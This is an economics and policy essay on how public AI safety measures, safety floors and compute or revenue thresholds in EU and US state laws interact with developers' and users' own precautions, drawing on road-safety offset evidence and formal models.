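Some public measures, such as official alerts about weak points in hospital software, make private precautions more useful instead of replacing them. Suppose that x hours of repair and g alerts together prevent xg units of harm, and that the repairs cost kx²/2. Each hour of repair then prevents g units of harm, and the hospital chooses x = λg/k. The value of the alerts, after subtracting the cost of the repairs, is

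(g² / 2k) × (1 − (1 − λ)²)

The alerts are worth a quarter less if λ is 0.5 or 1.5 than if it is 1. With k = 1 and 10 alerts, a well-informed hospital (λ = 1) does 10 hours of repairs, which prevent 100 units of harm at a cost of 50, so the alerts are worth 50. A hospital with a λ of 0.5 does 5 hours, which prevent 50 units of harm at a cost of 12.5. A hospital with a λ of 1.5 does 15 hours, which prevent 150 units at a cost of 112.5. The alerts are worth 37.5 in both cases.

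The cut of a quarter applies however many alerts the state issues, so the regulator should spend less on them than it would if hospitals were well informed. Here the loss from misjudged precaution is g²(1 − λ)²/2k, which increases with g. An alert raises the stakes of the hospital's decision, so misjudging the risk does more harm. In this case, more distant beliefs lead the regulator to do less, as in the condition that Salanié and Treich identify.

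If λ is above 2, the alerts do more harm than good. A hospital with a λ of 3 would respond to 10 alerts with 30 hours of repairs, spending 450 to prevent 300 units of harm. A hospital whose staff have other urgent work might therefore be better off with fewer alerts. Hospitals that underestimate the risk would get the full value of the alerts if something else, such as a legal duty to repair known faults, raised their repairs to the right level.

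Extra public provision can also fail to reduce harm when people cut their own precaution by one unit for every unit the state adds. Suppose the expected harm is Le^−(x+g), where L is the harm with no precaution, x is private precaution and g is public provision, and each unit of x costs c. People stop adding precaution when total protection, x + g, reaches ln(λL/c). If the state adds a unit, they drop a unit, and the remaining harm stays at c/λ. The marginal value of g is therefore c, the private cost saved, whatever λ is. Once x reaches zero, people have no precaution left to drop, and the marginal value of g jumps to c/λ, which is twice c if λ is 0.5.

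The business that checks its AI agent's payments is in this position, because each hour of checking costs 15 and halves the remaining harm. In the worked example about testing, the developer stopped cutting back sooner because its marginal cost fell as it cut. The business has no such reason to stop, because every hour of checking costs the same.

Suppose the state offers an equally effective checking service that costs taxpayers 16 an hour for each business, and that λ is 0.5.

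| Hours of public checking | Hours of the business's own checking | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 43 | 61 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 43 | 62 |
| 2 | 0 | 25 | 57 |

One hour of public checking makes the business no safer, because it only replaces checking the business would have done itself, at a cost of 16 instead of 15. The second hour does a lot of good because the business has almost no checking of its own left to cut. A government that tried one hour first would conclude that the service didn't work, although two hours would be better than none. If businesses have accurate beliefs about the risk, the state shouldn't offer the service, since they can do the same checking for less. Underestimation therefore justifies public provision here, but only if the state provides more checking than businesses would have done themselves. The service must also be fairly cheap, because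 at 20 an hour, two hours would bring the total cost to 65, which is worse than leaving businesses alone.

### Applying the test to AI safety measures

Small differences in a public measure's design can determine whether it replaces private precautions or makes them more useful. A national agency that shuts down criminals' servers leaves fewer attacks for each hospital to stop, so a hospital that spends too little on security loses less. Similarly, a state institute that finds a flaw and has the developer repair it leaves less for the developer to miss. Both measures are likely to reduce the loss from misjudging how much precaution to take, unless private precautions fall by almost as much as public ones rise. Free testing software makes private precautions more useful, but it may increase the loss because a developer that underestimates the risk might hardly use it.

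The more people underestimate a risk, the stronger the case for public measures that work without their help. DNA screening is an example. If the state maintains a list of dangerous sequences and leaves suppliers to check orders against it, the list is more valuable to suppliers that take the risk seriously. A supplier that thinks the danger negligible may not check, and its customers will be no safer. If a public body instead screens every order before a supplier can fill it, the protection doesn't depend on what the supplier believes.

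A regulator can sometimes apply the test without knowing whether people underestimate or overestimate the risk, which helps when experts disagree. Worried specialists might conclude that a group of business owners is complacent, while sceptical specialists conclude that the same owners are too anxious. Both could still agree that the owners' mistake is a reason to provide more of a measure that reduces the need for private precautions. But they would disagree about how large the harm is, and so about how much to provide in the first place.

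Setting the exact amount of public provision requires an estimate of λ and of how strongly people respond. Developers have no obligation to reveal their beliefs, and those who want lighter regulation have a reason to misreport them. The same problem affects taxes. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) find in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that corrective taxes fail to achieve the best outcome when people disagree about AI's risks and the regulator cannot observe what developers expect.

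A mistake in estimating the cost of public money could easily change the best level of provision by more than the whole adjustment for misperception does. Taxes distort people's choices, so raising one unit of revenue can cost society more than one unit. If it costs 1.1, the best g in the testing example with a λ of 0.5 falls from 2.65 to 2.47, which is below the 2.5 that a regulator ignoring the cost of taxation would choose for a well-informed developer. Simulations based on COVID-19 in *Public safety under imperfect taxation* (2021) also suggest that imperfect taxation lowers the best level of public safety, although the effect depends critically on what is wrong with the tax system.

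## How far public safety measures crowd out private ones

When the state makes something safer, people may take fewer precautions themselves for several reasons. With *substitution*, the public measure has already removed some of the harm, so further private precautions prevent less. With *false reassurance*, people overestimate how much the measure has reduced the risk, so their λ falls. *Loss of motive* affects people who took care because they thought it was right. Once a law sets a minimum, they may do only that, and if it sets a fine, they may treat the fine as the price of being careless.

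The business that checks its AI agent's payments can illustrate all of these. As before, the expected harm without checking is 100 a week, and each hour of checking costs 15 and halves the remaining harm. Suppose a state institute finds a flaw in the agent, and the developer's repair reduces the expected harm without checking from 100 to 50. In the last row of the table, there is instead no repair, and the agent's mistakes hurt the business's suppliers. The managers check for 2.2 hours out of a sense of duty, until a law requires one hour.

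| What happens | Hours of checking | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|
| No public measure | 2.2 | 22 |
| Repair, and beliefs stay accurate (substitution) | 1.2 | 22 |
| Repair, and λ falls to 0.5 (false reassurance) | 0.2 | 43 |
| Law requires one hour, and managers do no more (loss of motive) | 1.0 | 50 |

The *offset* is the share of the expected safety gain that people's responses cancel. If the business had kept checking for 2.2 hours, the repair would have cut the remaining harm from 22 to 11. Substitution keeps the harm at 22, an offset of 100 per cent. False reassurance raises it to 43, an offset of about 300 per cent.

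A measure can be worthwhile despite a large offset. With substitution, the business is no safer but saves an hour of checking, worth 15. Even the falsely reassured business is better off, because its combined total for harm and checking falls from 55 to 46. But if the losses fell on its suppliers, the suppliers would suffer twice as much harm as before and save nothing.

### Car safety

Most of the evidence on offsets comes from roads. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the US government required cars in the mid to late 1960s to have seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. The economist Sam Peltzman studied trends in road deaths before and after these rules, and concluded in a 1975 article that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser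 Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Trump Is Deregulating in the Wrong Way* (2025), he found that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians died, which suggests that drivers took more risks and moved some of the danger onto others.

Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz (2010) explain the model behind this in *Beneficial safety decreases*. A driver chooses how long to spend on a journey and how much to spend on precautions. Driving faster saves time but makes a crash more likely. If a padded dashboard makes crashes less harmful, the driver has less to gain from going slowly and so speeds up. This substitution can happen even when the driver judges the risk correctly. The driver gets home sooner, but pedestrians face faster cars and get no protection from the padding.

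Peltzman's own claims varied in strength. In his longer study, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he described the evidence more cautiously, as broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking". In 2025, an interviewer asked him whether such responses merely make the benefits of regulation smaller than people expect. He agreed, and said he always tells people to wear their seat belts.

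Later work mostly contradicts Peltzman's finding of a full offset. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* rebuilt his time-series equations and found the results unstable. It also argued that he had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones, and that his conclusions about young drivers didn't match their accident records. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found little or no offset.

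Leon Robertson, another critic, cited several studies in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) in which seat belts and safer designs had substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. In *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981), he analysed individual vehicles instead of national trends, using 236,000 that were involved in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978 and allowing for their type and age. He estimated that the federal standards had prevented 37,000 deaths in those four years. The regulated vehicles were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists. This is the most damaging result for Peltzman's account, in which those deaths should have risen.

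Seat belt laws provide another test because US states introduced them at different times. In a 2003 study, Cohen and Einav compared belt use and deaths across states and years. They found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government's road safety agency had estimated, and they found no significant evidence that belts made people drive less carefully. The Angry Bear blog post *Peltzman Effect* cites the study as evidence against an offset. The gap between the two estimates could reflect a small offset, but the agency may instead have overestimated how many deaths belts prevent.

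### When safety features backfire

Other safety features seem to have had much larger offsets. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz describe research in which drivers with antilock brakes drove faster, followed other cars more closely and had as many accidents per hour as drivers without them. The offset was therefore about 100 per cent when measured per hour of driving, but the drivers with antilock brakes may have had fewer accidents per mile because they covered more distance in an hour.

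In 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration required "child-proof" caps on some medicines, and the rate of fatal accidental poisonings among children rose substantially. Viscusi concluded that the rule led to 3,500 additional poisonings a year from painkillers among children under five. If he is right, the offset was well over 100 per cent, probably because parents trusted the caps and became less careful about where they kept the bottles. However, comparing poisonings before and after a national rule can't fully rule out other causes.

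In a large experiment, learner drivers who received extensive, state-of-the-art training had more crashes than those who received minimal training or none. This may be partly because they got their licences sooner and so spent more time on the road.

These cases suggest that people relax their own precautions most in response to safety measures they notice. A driver can feel antilock brakes working and a parent handles a child-resistant cap every day, but a padded dashboard makes no difference to an ordinary journey. If the same is true of AI, a safety badge on a chatbot would reduce users' own checking more than a repair they never hear about.

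Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz also show in theory how a safety improvement can leave people worse off. In their model, someone accepts a chance p of being harmed in return for a chance α√p of some benefit, such as arriving early. Safer surroundings mean a higher α. The person chooses p carefully but underestimates the risk of their behaviour, and in the paper's numerical example this mistake grows sharply when they aim for a p of about 12 per cent. The effect of a small improvement in safety follows from the paper's formulas:

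| α | Risk the person means to take | Risk they actually take | Their welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 11.9% | 14.9% | 0.117 |
| 0.70 | 12.3% | 22.0% | 0.108 |

The improvement leads the person to take slightly more risk, to the point where their judgement is worst. With accurate beliefs, they would have gained from the improvement. But the harm occurs only when α is between about 0.688 and 0.706, so the example shows that harmful improvements are possible, not that they are common. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz think road planners sometimes use the idea in reverse. They cite a Dutch experiment in which planners removed the lines at the edges of roads to slow drivers down, and later evaluations suggested that this worked. Making an AI agent ask for approval before each large payment might similarly keep its users alert, although people can also get used to clicking "yes".

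### Flood relief and late parents

Disaster relief pays for some flood damage rather than preventing it, which gives households less reason to insure. Suppose a household has a 1 in 100 chance of losing 1,000, insurance costs 10, and the government pays 40 per cent of uninsured losses. Insurance then saves the household an average of only 6, so it may not buy a policy it would have bought without relief. But a household that puts the chance at 1 in 500 thinks the policy is worth only 2 even without relief, so it wouldn't have bought insurance anyway and relief crowds out nothing.

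The low early take-up of American flood insurance doesn't show how much the expectation of disaster relief reduced demand for it. Measuring that effect would require comparing similar households that expected different amounts of relief. Even then, a fall in insurance would not mean an equal fall in physical protection against floods, since insurance covers flood damage but doesn't prevent it.

Some of the best evidence on loss of motive comes from day-care centres in Israel. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini observed ten centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. From the fifth week, six of them charged parents 10 shekels for each child they collected at least ten minutes late. The number of late parents at those centres rose to roughly twice its earlier level and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The fine may have made parents feel less guilty about keeping staff waiting,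 because lateness had become something they could buy.

Gneezy and Rustichini's other explanation is that parents had not known how the centres would react to lateness, and learned from the fine that the worst outcome was fairly mild. Either explanation could apply to a developer. If its staff test models because they think it would be wrong not to, a small fine for skipping a test might weaken that feeling. If the company tests because it fears how the government would react to an accident, a small fine might show that it has little to fear. Repealing the fine might not undo either effect. But the centres' experience is a warning only about small fines, since a large one could still have made parents arrive on time.

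The table compares the offsets.

| Measure | Offset | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Car safety standards | About 100% | Peltzman's 1975 article, from trends in road deaths |
| Car safety standards | Little or none | Garbacz, re-estimating the same model; Robertson, from crash records |
| Seat belt laws | None that was statistically significant | Cohen and Einav, comparing states |
| Antilock brakes | About 100% per hour of driving | Research that Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz describe |
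| Child-resistant caps | More than 100% | Viscusi, from poisonings after the rule |
| Flood relief | Unknown | Participation figures alone |
| Fines for lateness | More than 100% | Gneezy and Rustichini, from a field experiment |

The size of the offset varies too much to set a standard discount for AI policy. A regulator would have rejected car safety standards that probably saved tens of thousands of lives if it had assumed a full offset, and would have missed the problem with the caps if it had assumed none.

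### How a weak rule can let a developer cut back

Several companies often work on the same AI product. A developer trains a general-purpose model, and specialists then adapt it for particular uses, such as summarising medical records. A rule for one company can therefore crowd out another's precautions. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a game that has four steps:

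1. The regulator announces a *floor*, or minimum level of safety, for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue from the product.
3. The developer pays to bring the model up to some level of safety.
4. The specialist decides whether to pay for further improvements, and the companies share the revenue.

A safer product earns more. Either company can walk away, in which case both get nothing. In the simplest version, safety is the only thing they choose. Let d be the safety of the developer's model and t the safety of the finished product. If the product earns t and they split it equally, the payoffs are

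developer: t/2 − d²

specialist: t/2 − (t − d)²

The squared terms are each company's costs, so each additional unit of safety costs more than the last. Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer has done, because beyond that point more safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. If the developer does less, the finished product is therefore less safe by the same amount and earns less. The developer's best choice is also 0.25, so final safety is 0.5.

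Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49, just below the 0.5 the companies already reach. The developer can now leave all the safety work to the specialist. Its revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.245, but it saves its whole safety cost of 0.0625. The specialist accepts because it still earns slightly more than nothing. The table shows this rule and others, with revenue still split equally.

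| Developer's floor | Specialist's floor | Developer's safety (d) | Final safety (t) | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With an equal split, any floor for the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 leads the developer to stop its own safety work. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer would lose more revenue by stopping than it would save. Above 0.5, the final product is safer than without a rule, but the developer does only enough safety work to keep the specialist from walking away.

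Laufer and colleagues let the companies renegotiate the split once they know the rule. With a floor of 0.49, final safety is again 0.49. The developer does almost as much work as before, but it takes 88 per cent of the revenue and leaves the specialist with no profit.

They prove that some floor backfires whenever both companies receive part of the revenue and costs take this squared form. To backfire, the floor must apply only to the specialist and be lower than the safety the companies would reach without it. The range of floors that backfire is wider when the developer gets a larger share of the revenue. They also solved 49,686 versions of a richer game, in which the companies choose both safety and performance. Some floors backfired there too, and these were again just below the unregulated level and fell mainly on the specialist.

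Floors on both companies can make them both better off. With floors of 0.5 and 1, final safety doubles, and each company's payoff rises from 0.19 to 0.25. The companies can't achieve this just by promising each other to do more. If the developer did its 0.5 first, the specialist could add 0.25 instead of 0.5 and raise its own payoff from 0.25 to 0.31. The developer's payoff would fall to 0.125, less than the 0.19 it would have earned without the promise. The rule makes the promise believable, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation. A contract with a safety clause could also do this if both companies could check the work and enforce the clause, but such contracts aren't possible in the game.

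Whether a safety floor raises or lowers safety depends partly on what customers believe. Suppose customers underestimate the value of safety by half, so that the product earns t/2 instead of t. Without a rule, the companies then reach a safety level of only 0.25. A floor of 0.4 for the specialist alone raises that to 0.4, whereas with well-informed customers it would lower safety from 0.5 to 0.4. When the public underestimates a risk, companies do less voluntarily, so a modest floor is more likely to exceed what they would do anyway. To judge whether a floor is weak, a regulator therefore has to know how safe the products would be without it.

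### A model in which floors don't backfire

Tsoy (2026) reaches a different conclusion about floors in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. In his model, one developer supplies AI to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. Unsafe answers, such as bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, cost the agencies money through lost reputation or penalties. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for more safety training to reduce these errors.

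In Tsoy's model, each agency has a target for the total amount of safety training and makes up whatever the developer leaves undone. Suppose the target is 10. If the developer's training is worth 4 to each agency, each adds 6. If the developer raises its contribution to 7, each adds 3, so the total stays at 10. The total rises only if the developer contributes more than 10, at which point the agencies add nothing. More training by the developer can therefore crowd out an equal amount by the agencies, but it never makes the product less safe.

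Floors work in a similar way. If the regulator requires each agency's chatbot to reach a total of 8, nothing changes, because the agencies already reach 10. If it requires 12, the total rises to 12, and the developer does at least as much as before. A floor for the developer never reduces the total, but it may not increase it. For example, if the developer has to go from 4 to 7, the agencies do less and the total stays at 10. Very strict floors can reduce profits so much that agencies stop using the model or the developer leaves the market.

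Tsoy says the result differs from Laufer and colleagues' because they use stylised squared costs and don't directly model competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain seems particularly important. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the companies agree on how to split revenue before either does any safety work. Once the specialist has to meet a safety floor, the developer gets the same revenue whether or not it helps with safety. In Tsoy's model, the developer does its safety work first and negotiates its fee afterwards. A model that needs less additional training is worth more to an agency, so the developer can charge more for it.

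The backfire in the earlier example disappears if only the bargain changes. Suppose the developer works first, and the companies then agree on a flat fee that splits the remaining gain equally. Without a rule, the developer chooses 0.25 and the specialist adds 0.5, because the specialist now keeps all the revenue from its own improvements. Final safety is 0.75. If the regulator sets a floor of 0.7 for the specialist, the developer could again do nothing, but the specialist would have to spend much more and would agree only to a lower fee. Doing nothing would reduce the developer's payoff from 0.19 to 0.105, so it still chooses 0.25.

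Whether a weak safety floor backfires may therefore depend on how developers charge for their models. A bank that tests several models before negotiating a licence can pay less for one that needs a lot of extra work, but a start-up that has already promised a developer a fixed share of its revenue can't. The regulator could make a weak floor less likely to backfire by making it easy for customers to compare models' safety before they agree on a price, which would help them pay more for models that need less extra work.

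Tsoy's result covers everyday errors, not catastrophes. He assumes that accidents become steadily rarer as companies add safety data, that the firms using the model are alike, and that the regulator enforces its rules perfectly. The agencies care about safety because mistakes cost them money, so they would have much less reason to make up for a developer's poor safeguards if the main danger were a criminal using the model to attack hospitals. Laufer and colleagues' game has a similar limit because it treats safety as something that increases revenue.

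### Measuring the offset for AI

Both papers are theoretical, so they can show how crowding out might happen but not how much testing any real developer has dropped. The field studies measured drivers, parents and households, who may respond very differently from AI companies or their users. None of this work therefore gives a regulator a causal estimate to use in the provision rule for AI.

Comparing developers' voluntary testing before and after a new AI law would repeat the weakness in Peltzman's study. Testing might shrink because the law made it acceptable to do only the minimum, or because rivals released models faster that year. It might also grow because newer models were more dangerous, which would hide any crowding out. When a law in the European Union or a large American state covers all the main developers at once, there is no similar group for comparison. A better test would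 compare the safety work that the law requires with the work it doesn't mention, within the same company. Another would compare companies just above and just below the size at which the law begins to apply, though companies might move below that threshold to avoid the law.

Researchers could measure false reassurance among users more easily. They could give office workers AI-written answers that contain known errors, show a safety certificate to a random half of them, and count how many errors each group catches. Suppose uncertified models make 100 errors in 1,000 answers and users catch 60 per cent of them, so 40 get through. If certified models make 50 errors and users check just as carefully, 20 get through. If the certificate reduces the share they catch to 45 per cent, about 28 get through, and nearly 40 per cent of the benefit is lost. Certification would increase the number of errors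 that get through only if users caught fewer than 20 per cent of them. But if certified models were no safer than the rest, any fall in checking would let more errors through.

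## Setting one rule for developers who differ

Regulators usually write a single safety rule for all developers, though a regulator that knew every developer's risks and costs could set a separate requirement for each. Regulators can't see how dangerous an unreleased model is or what another month of testing would cost. Asking developers doesn't help much, because one that admits to a high risk gets a stricter requirement. Agencies are also expected by law to treat similar companies alike. If an agency ordered one developer to test for six months and its rival for two, it would have to justify the difference in court, and both companies would lobby for a shorter test. A single requirement is also easier to enforce, because an inspector only has to check whether a company has met it.

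Korobkin (2009), in *Libertarian Welfarism*, uses airbags to illustrate the problem with setting one rule for people who differ. Some car buyers would be better off paying for airbags and giving up a trip, and others would be better off taking the trip. Even if officials knew who was in each group, they couldn't practically write a rule for each person, so the requirement has to cover all car sales or none. Korobkin concludes that such a rule must harm many people even if it benefits many others.

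### What a single requirement costs

Suppose that a rule fixes an exact level of safety, q, for every developer. The regulator should raise q until

average marginal cost = average marginal harm avoided

where the averages are taken over all developers. Their perception factors don't appear in this condition, because an exact requirement leaves them no decision to get wrong. But a level that is right on average can be wrong for every developer. One with an unusually dangerous model stops at q even though more testing would prevent much more harm than it costs, while one with a harmless model has to keep testing long after it is worthwhile.

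For a developer whose ideal level is x*, the loss is about r(q − x*)²/2, where r is again the rate at which the gap between marginal cost and marginal benefit widens. If r is the same for everyone, the best q is the average of the ideal levels, and

average loss = r × variance of the ideal levels / 2

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so doubling the differences between developers quadruples the loss.

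Suppose r = 1 and two industries have three developers each. The ideal levels are 5, 6 and 7 in the first industry and 2, 4 and 12 in the second. Both average 6, so both get the same rule, but the total loss is 1 in the first industry and 28 in the second. Suppose also that without a rule each developer would choose half its ideal level, because it underestimates the risk, ignores other people's losses or both. The loss would then be 13.75 in the first industry and 20.5 in the second. The rule therefore removes most of the loss in the first industry but increases it in the second.

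When developers do half of what they should, an exact rule beats no rule only if the standard deviation of their ideal levels is less than about 58 per cent of the average. The standard deviation is 14 per cent of the average in the first industry and 72 per cent in the second.

### A floor for three developers

A floor is usually better than an exact requirement because it doesn't hold back developers that would do more anyway. In the second industry, each unit of safety prevents 2 units of harm at developer A, 4 at B and 12 at C, and x units cost x²/2. The ideal levels are therefore 2, 4 and 12, and each developer's loss is half the square of its shortfall or excess. The table again assumes that each would choose half its ideal level.

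| Rule | Safety at A, B and C | Losses at A, B and C | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1, 2, 6 | 0.5, 2, 18 | 20.5 |
| Exact requirement of 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 40.5 | 41.5 |
| Floor of 3 | 3, 3, 6 | 0.5, 0.5, 18 | 19 |
| Floor of 6 | 6, 6, 6 | 8, 2, 18 | 28 |
| Floor of 3 for A and B, 12 for C | 3, 3, 12 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |

The best single floor is 3, but it barely reduces the loss. C causes 18 of the 20.5 units of loss, but it already does 6, so a floor of 3 doesn't affect it. To make C do more, the regulator would have to set the floor above 6, which would make A do more than three times what its model warrants. A separate floor for C removes nearly all of the loss.

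The best single floor also depends on how many dangerous developers there are. If there were two developers like C, a floor of 3 would still be best. With three, the best floor would be 8.4, because the harm it prevented at those three would outweigh the waste at A and B. A regulator that doesn't know how many dangerous developers there are could therefore be unsure whether to make the rule lenient or strict, and a compromise would have few advantages.

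If all three developers had accurate beliefs and bore all the harm themselves, they would choose 2, 4 and 12 without a rule. A floor of 3 would then do 0.5 units of damage by making A test too much, and a floor of 6 would do 10 units. Differences between developers therefore don't justify a rule, and they make it harder for a rule to correct a mistake or an externality.

To set a separate floor for C, the regulator has to know which developer C is. If it mistakes B for C and applies the floor of 12 to B, B's loss rises to 32, C's stays at 6, and the total is 50.5, much worse than doing nothing. If the regulator can confuse C only with B, the separate floor beats a single floor of 3 when the regulator picks the right developer more than about 64 per cent of the time. The regulator should also set the strict floor below 12 to allow for its own mistakes. If it is right 80 per cent of the time,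 the best strict floor is 10.4, which brings the expected loss to 9.6.

### Developers who differ in what they believe

Floors work much better when developers face the same risk but hold different beliefs about it. In *Misestimates of Risk As a Reason for Regulation*, Rasmusen imagines that scientists agree on a risk of 100 per million meals from eating cow brains, while half of consumers think the risk is 0 and half think it is 150. The average belief is 75, which is too low, so a regulator might want to discourage the meal with a tax. The tax would be right for the first half, but the second half already avoid the meal too much, and the tax would push them further from the best choice.

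The same numbers can describe developers that should each do 100 units of testing, where half do none and half do 150. If the loss is proportional to the square of each developer's error, the average squared error is 6,250. A uniform push of 25 units raises the average to 100 but moves the two groups to 25 and 175, so the average squared error falls only to 5,625, a 10 per cent reduction in the loss. A floor of 100 raises the first group to 100 and leaves the second at 150, which lowers the average squared error to 1,250, an 80 per cent reduction.

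Rasmusen prefers accurate information, which could correct both groups at once, but he notes that people who think a risk is zero may see no reason to pay attention to new information about it. A floor works even if they ignore the information, but it doesn't reduce waste by the anxious half.

A regulator can't aim a public measure in this way. It has to choose one g for everyone, and the earlier testing example shows how far off it can be if it relies on the average λ. Suppose that half of developers have a λ of 0 and half have a λ of 1.5, with the cost of public testing per developer unchanged. The best g is 2.97, compared with 2.53 if every developer had the average λ of 0.75. The groups' mistakes don't cancel out, because public testing reduces the loss from each.

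Using the average in this case would raise the total cost per developer by only 0.56, to about 60. Mistaken beliefs add about 9.5 even at the best level of g, so getting the spread right matters more for the amount of public testing than for overall welfare. Still, a regulator can't learn which of these situations it faces from a survey that reports only an average or a median.

### Thresholds in current law

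Legislators can't sort developers by their true risk, so they sort them by things they can measure. The main laws on advanced AI use *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and three American states also use the developer's revenue. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describe the thresholds in New York and California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes nearly identical ones in Illinois.

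| Law | Compute threshold | Annual revenue for the heavier duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | None | August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | More than $500 million | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | More than $500 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | 10²⁶ | More than $500 million | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

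Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. The developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category. The European Commission can also add a model below the threshold because of what it can do or how many people use it. This makes capability part of the test, but it also creates more work for officials and leaves companies with less certainty.

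The American states mostly let developers set their own capability thresholds. The engrossed text of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes the capability thresholds it uses to recognise a catastrophic risk and what it does about the risks it finds. Because the developer chooses the thresholds, the rule depends on its own λ. A company that thinks its models are harmless can set them high and still comply fully. From 2028, independent auditors must check each year whether a large developer has met the law's requirements, but those requirements include no minimum level of safety.

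Under the Illinois bill, smaller developers above the compute threshold have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Only large developers can be fined for breaking these duties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The next table shows how the laws would treat some hypothetical companies.

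| Company | Systemic-risk duties in the EU | Duties in the three states |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, revenue $5 billion | Yes | Full |
| Same compute, revenue $100 million | Yes | Basic |
| Trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, revenue $5 billion | Yes | None |
| Trains a small general-purpose model that is unusually good at biology | Only if the Commission designates it | None |
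| A bank that runs AI agents on another company's model | No | None |

The state laws deliberately exclude the bank. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act. In Laufer and colleagues' model, weak floors backfire when they apply only to the specialist that adapts a model. Putting the duties on the original developer avoids that danger, but it lets deployers that underestimate their own risks choose their own precautions. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York also exempts qualifying academic research.

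The first version of New York's law counted a developer as large if it had spent more than $5 million in compute on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. A start-up that had spent $200 million on training and earned $50 million would have been large under that test, but it isn't under the amended one, which uses revenue. Revenue is a reasonable measure of which developers can afford an audit, but it is a poor measure of danger because low revenue doesn't make a developer's model safer.

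The states also limit which harms count. In the Illinois bill, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Cooley reports that California and New York use the same general categories. An ordinary error that an AI system causes in a power grid doesn't seem to fit any of these categories, though LEAP's experts named such errors among the most likely causes of a major harm event. A cyberattack on a hospital also seems to fall outside them if a criminal directs the model throughout.

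### How thresholds age, and how developers can avoid them

Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold at that level will catch more models that are no longer at the frontier. It may also miss more of the dangerous ones, because better training methods reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability halved every year, one that first took 4 × 10²⁶ operations would take 5 × 10²⁵ three years later, half the threshold. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future.

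A threshold also gives companies near it a reason to stay below it. Suppose the heavier duties cost a developer 10 units, and each 1 per cent cut to its planned training run loses it 1 unit through weaker performance. Any developer that could get below the threshold with a cut of less than 10 per cent would rather train less. Its model would avoid the heavier duties but be nearly as dangerous as before. Increasing duties gradually would reduce this incentive, because crossing any one threshold would add less to a developer's costs.

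Legislators have closed some obvious gaps. Illinois and New York count the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer can't qualify as small by splitting itself up. They also count the compute a developer uses to modify an existing model, as well as the compute used in the original training. Moving to another state doesn't help either because, as Crowell & Moring point out, the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois.

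Other gaps are harder to close. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model on a large model's output to give it similar abilities. The original RAISE Act expressly covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, while California's law doesn't mention them, according to JD Supra. Someone who distils another company's model could get much of its ability while using far less compute than the threshold. Revenue tests also lag behind growth because they use the previous calendar year's revenue. A developer that earned $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 wouldn't count as large until January 2028, and it might have released several powerful models during 2027.

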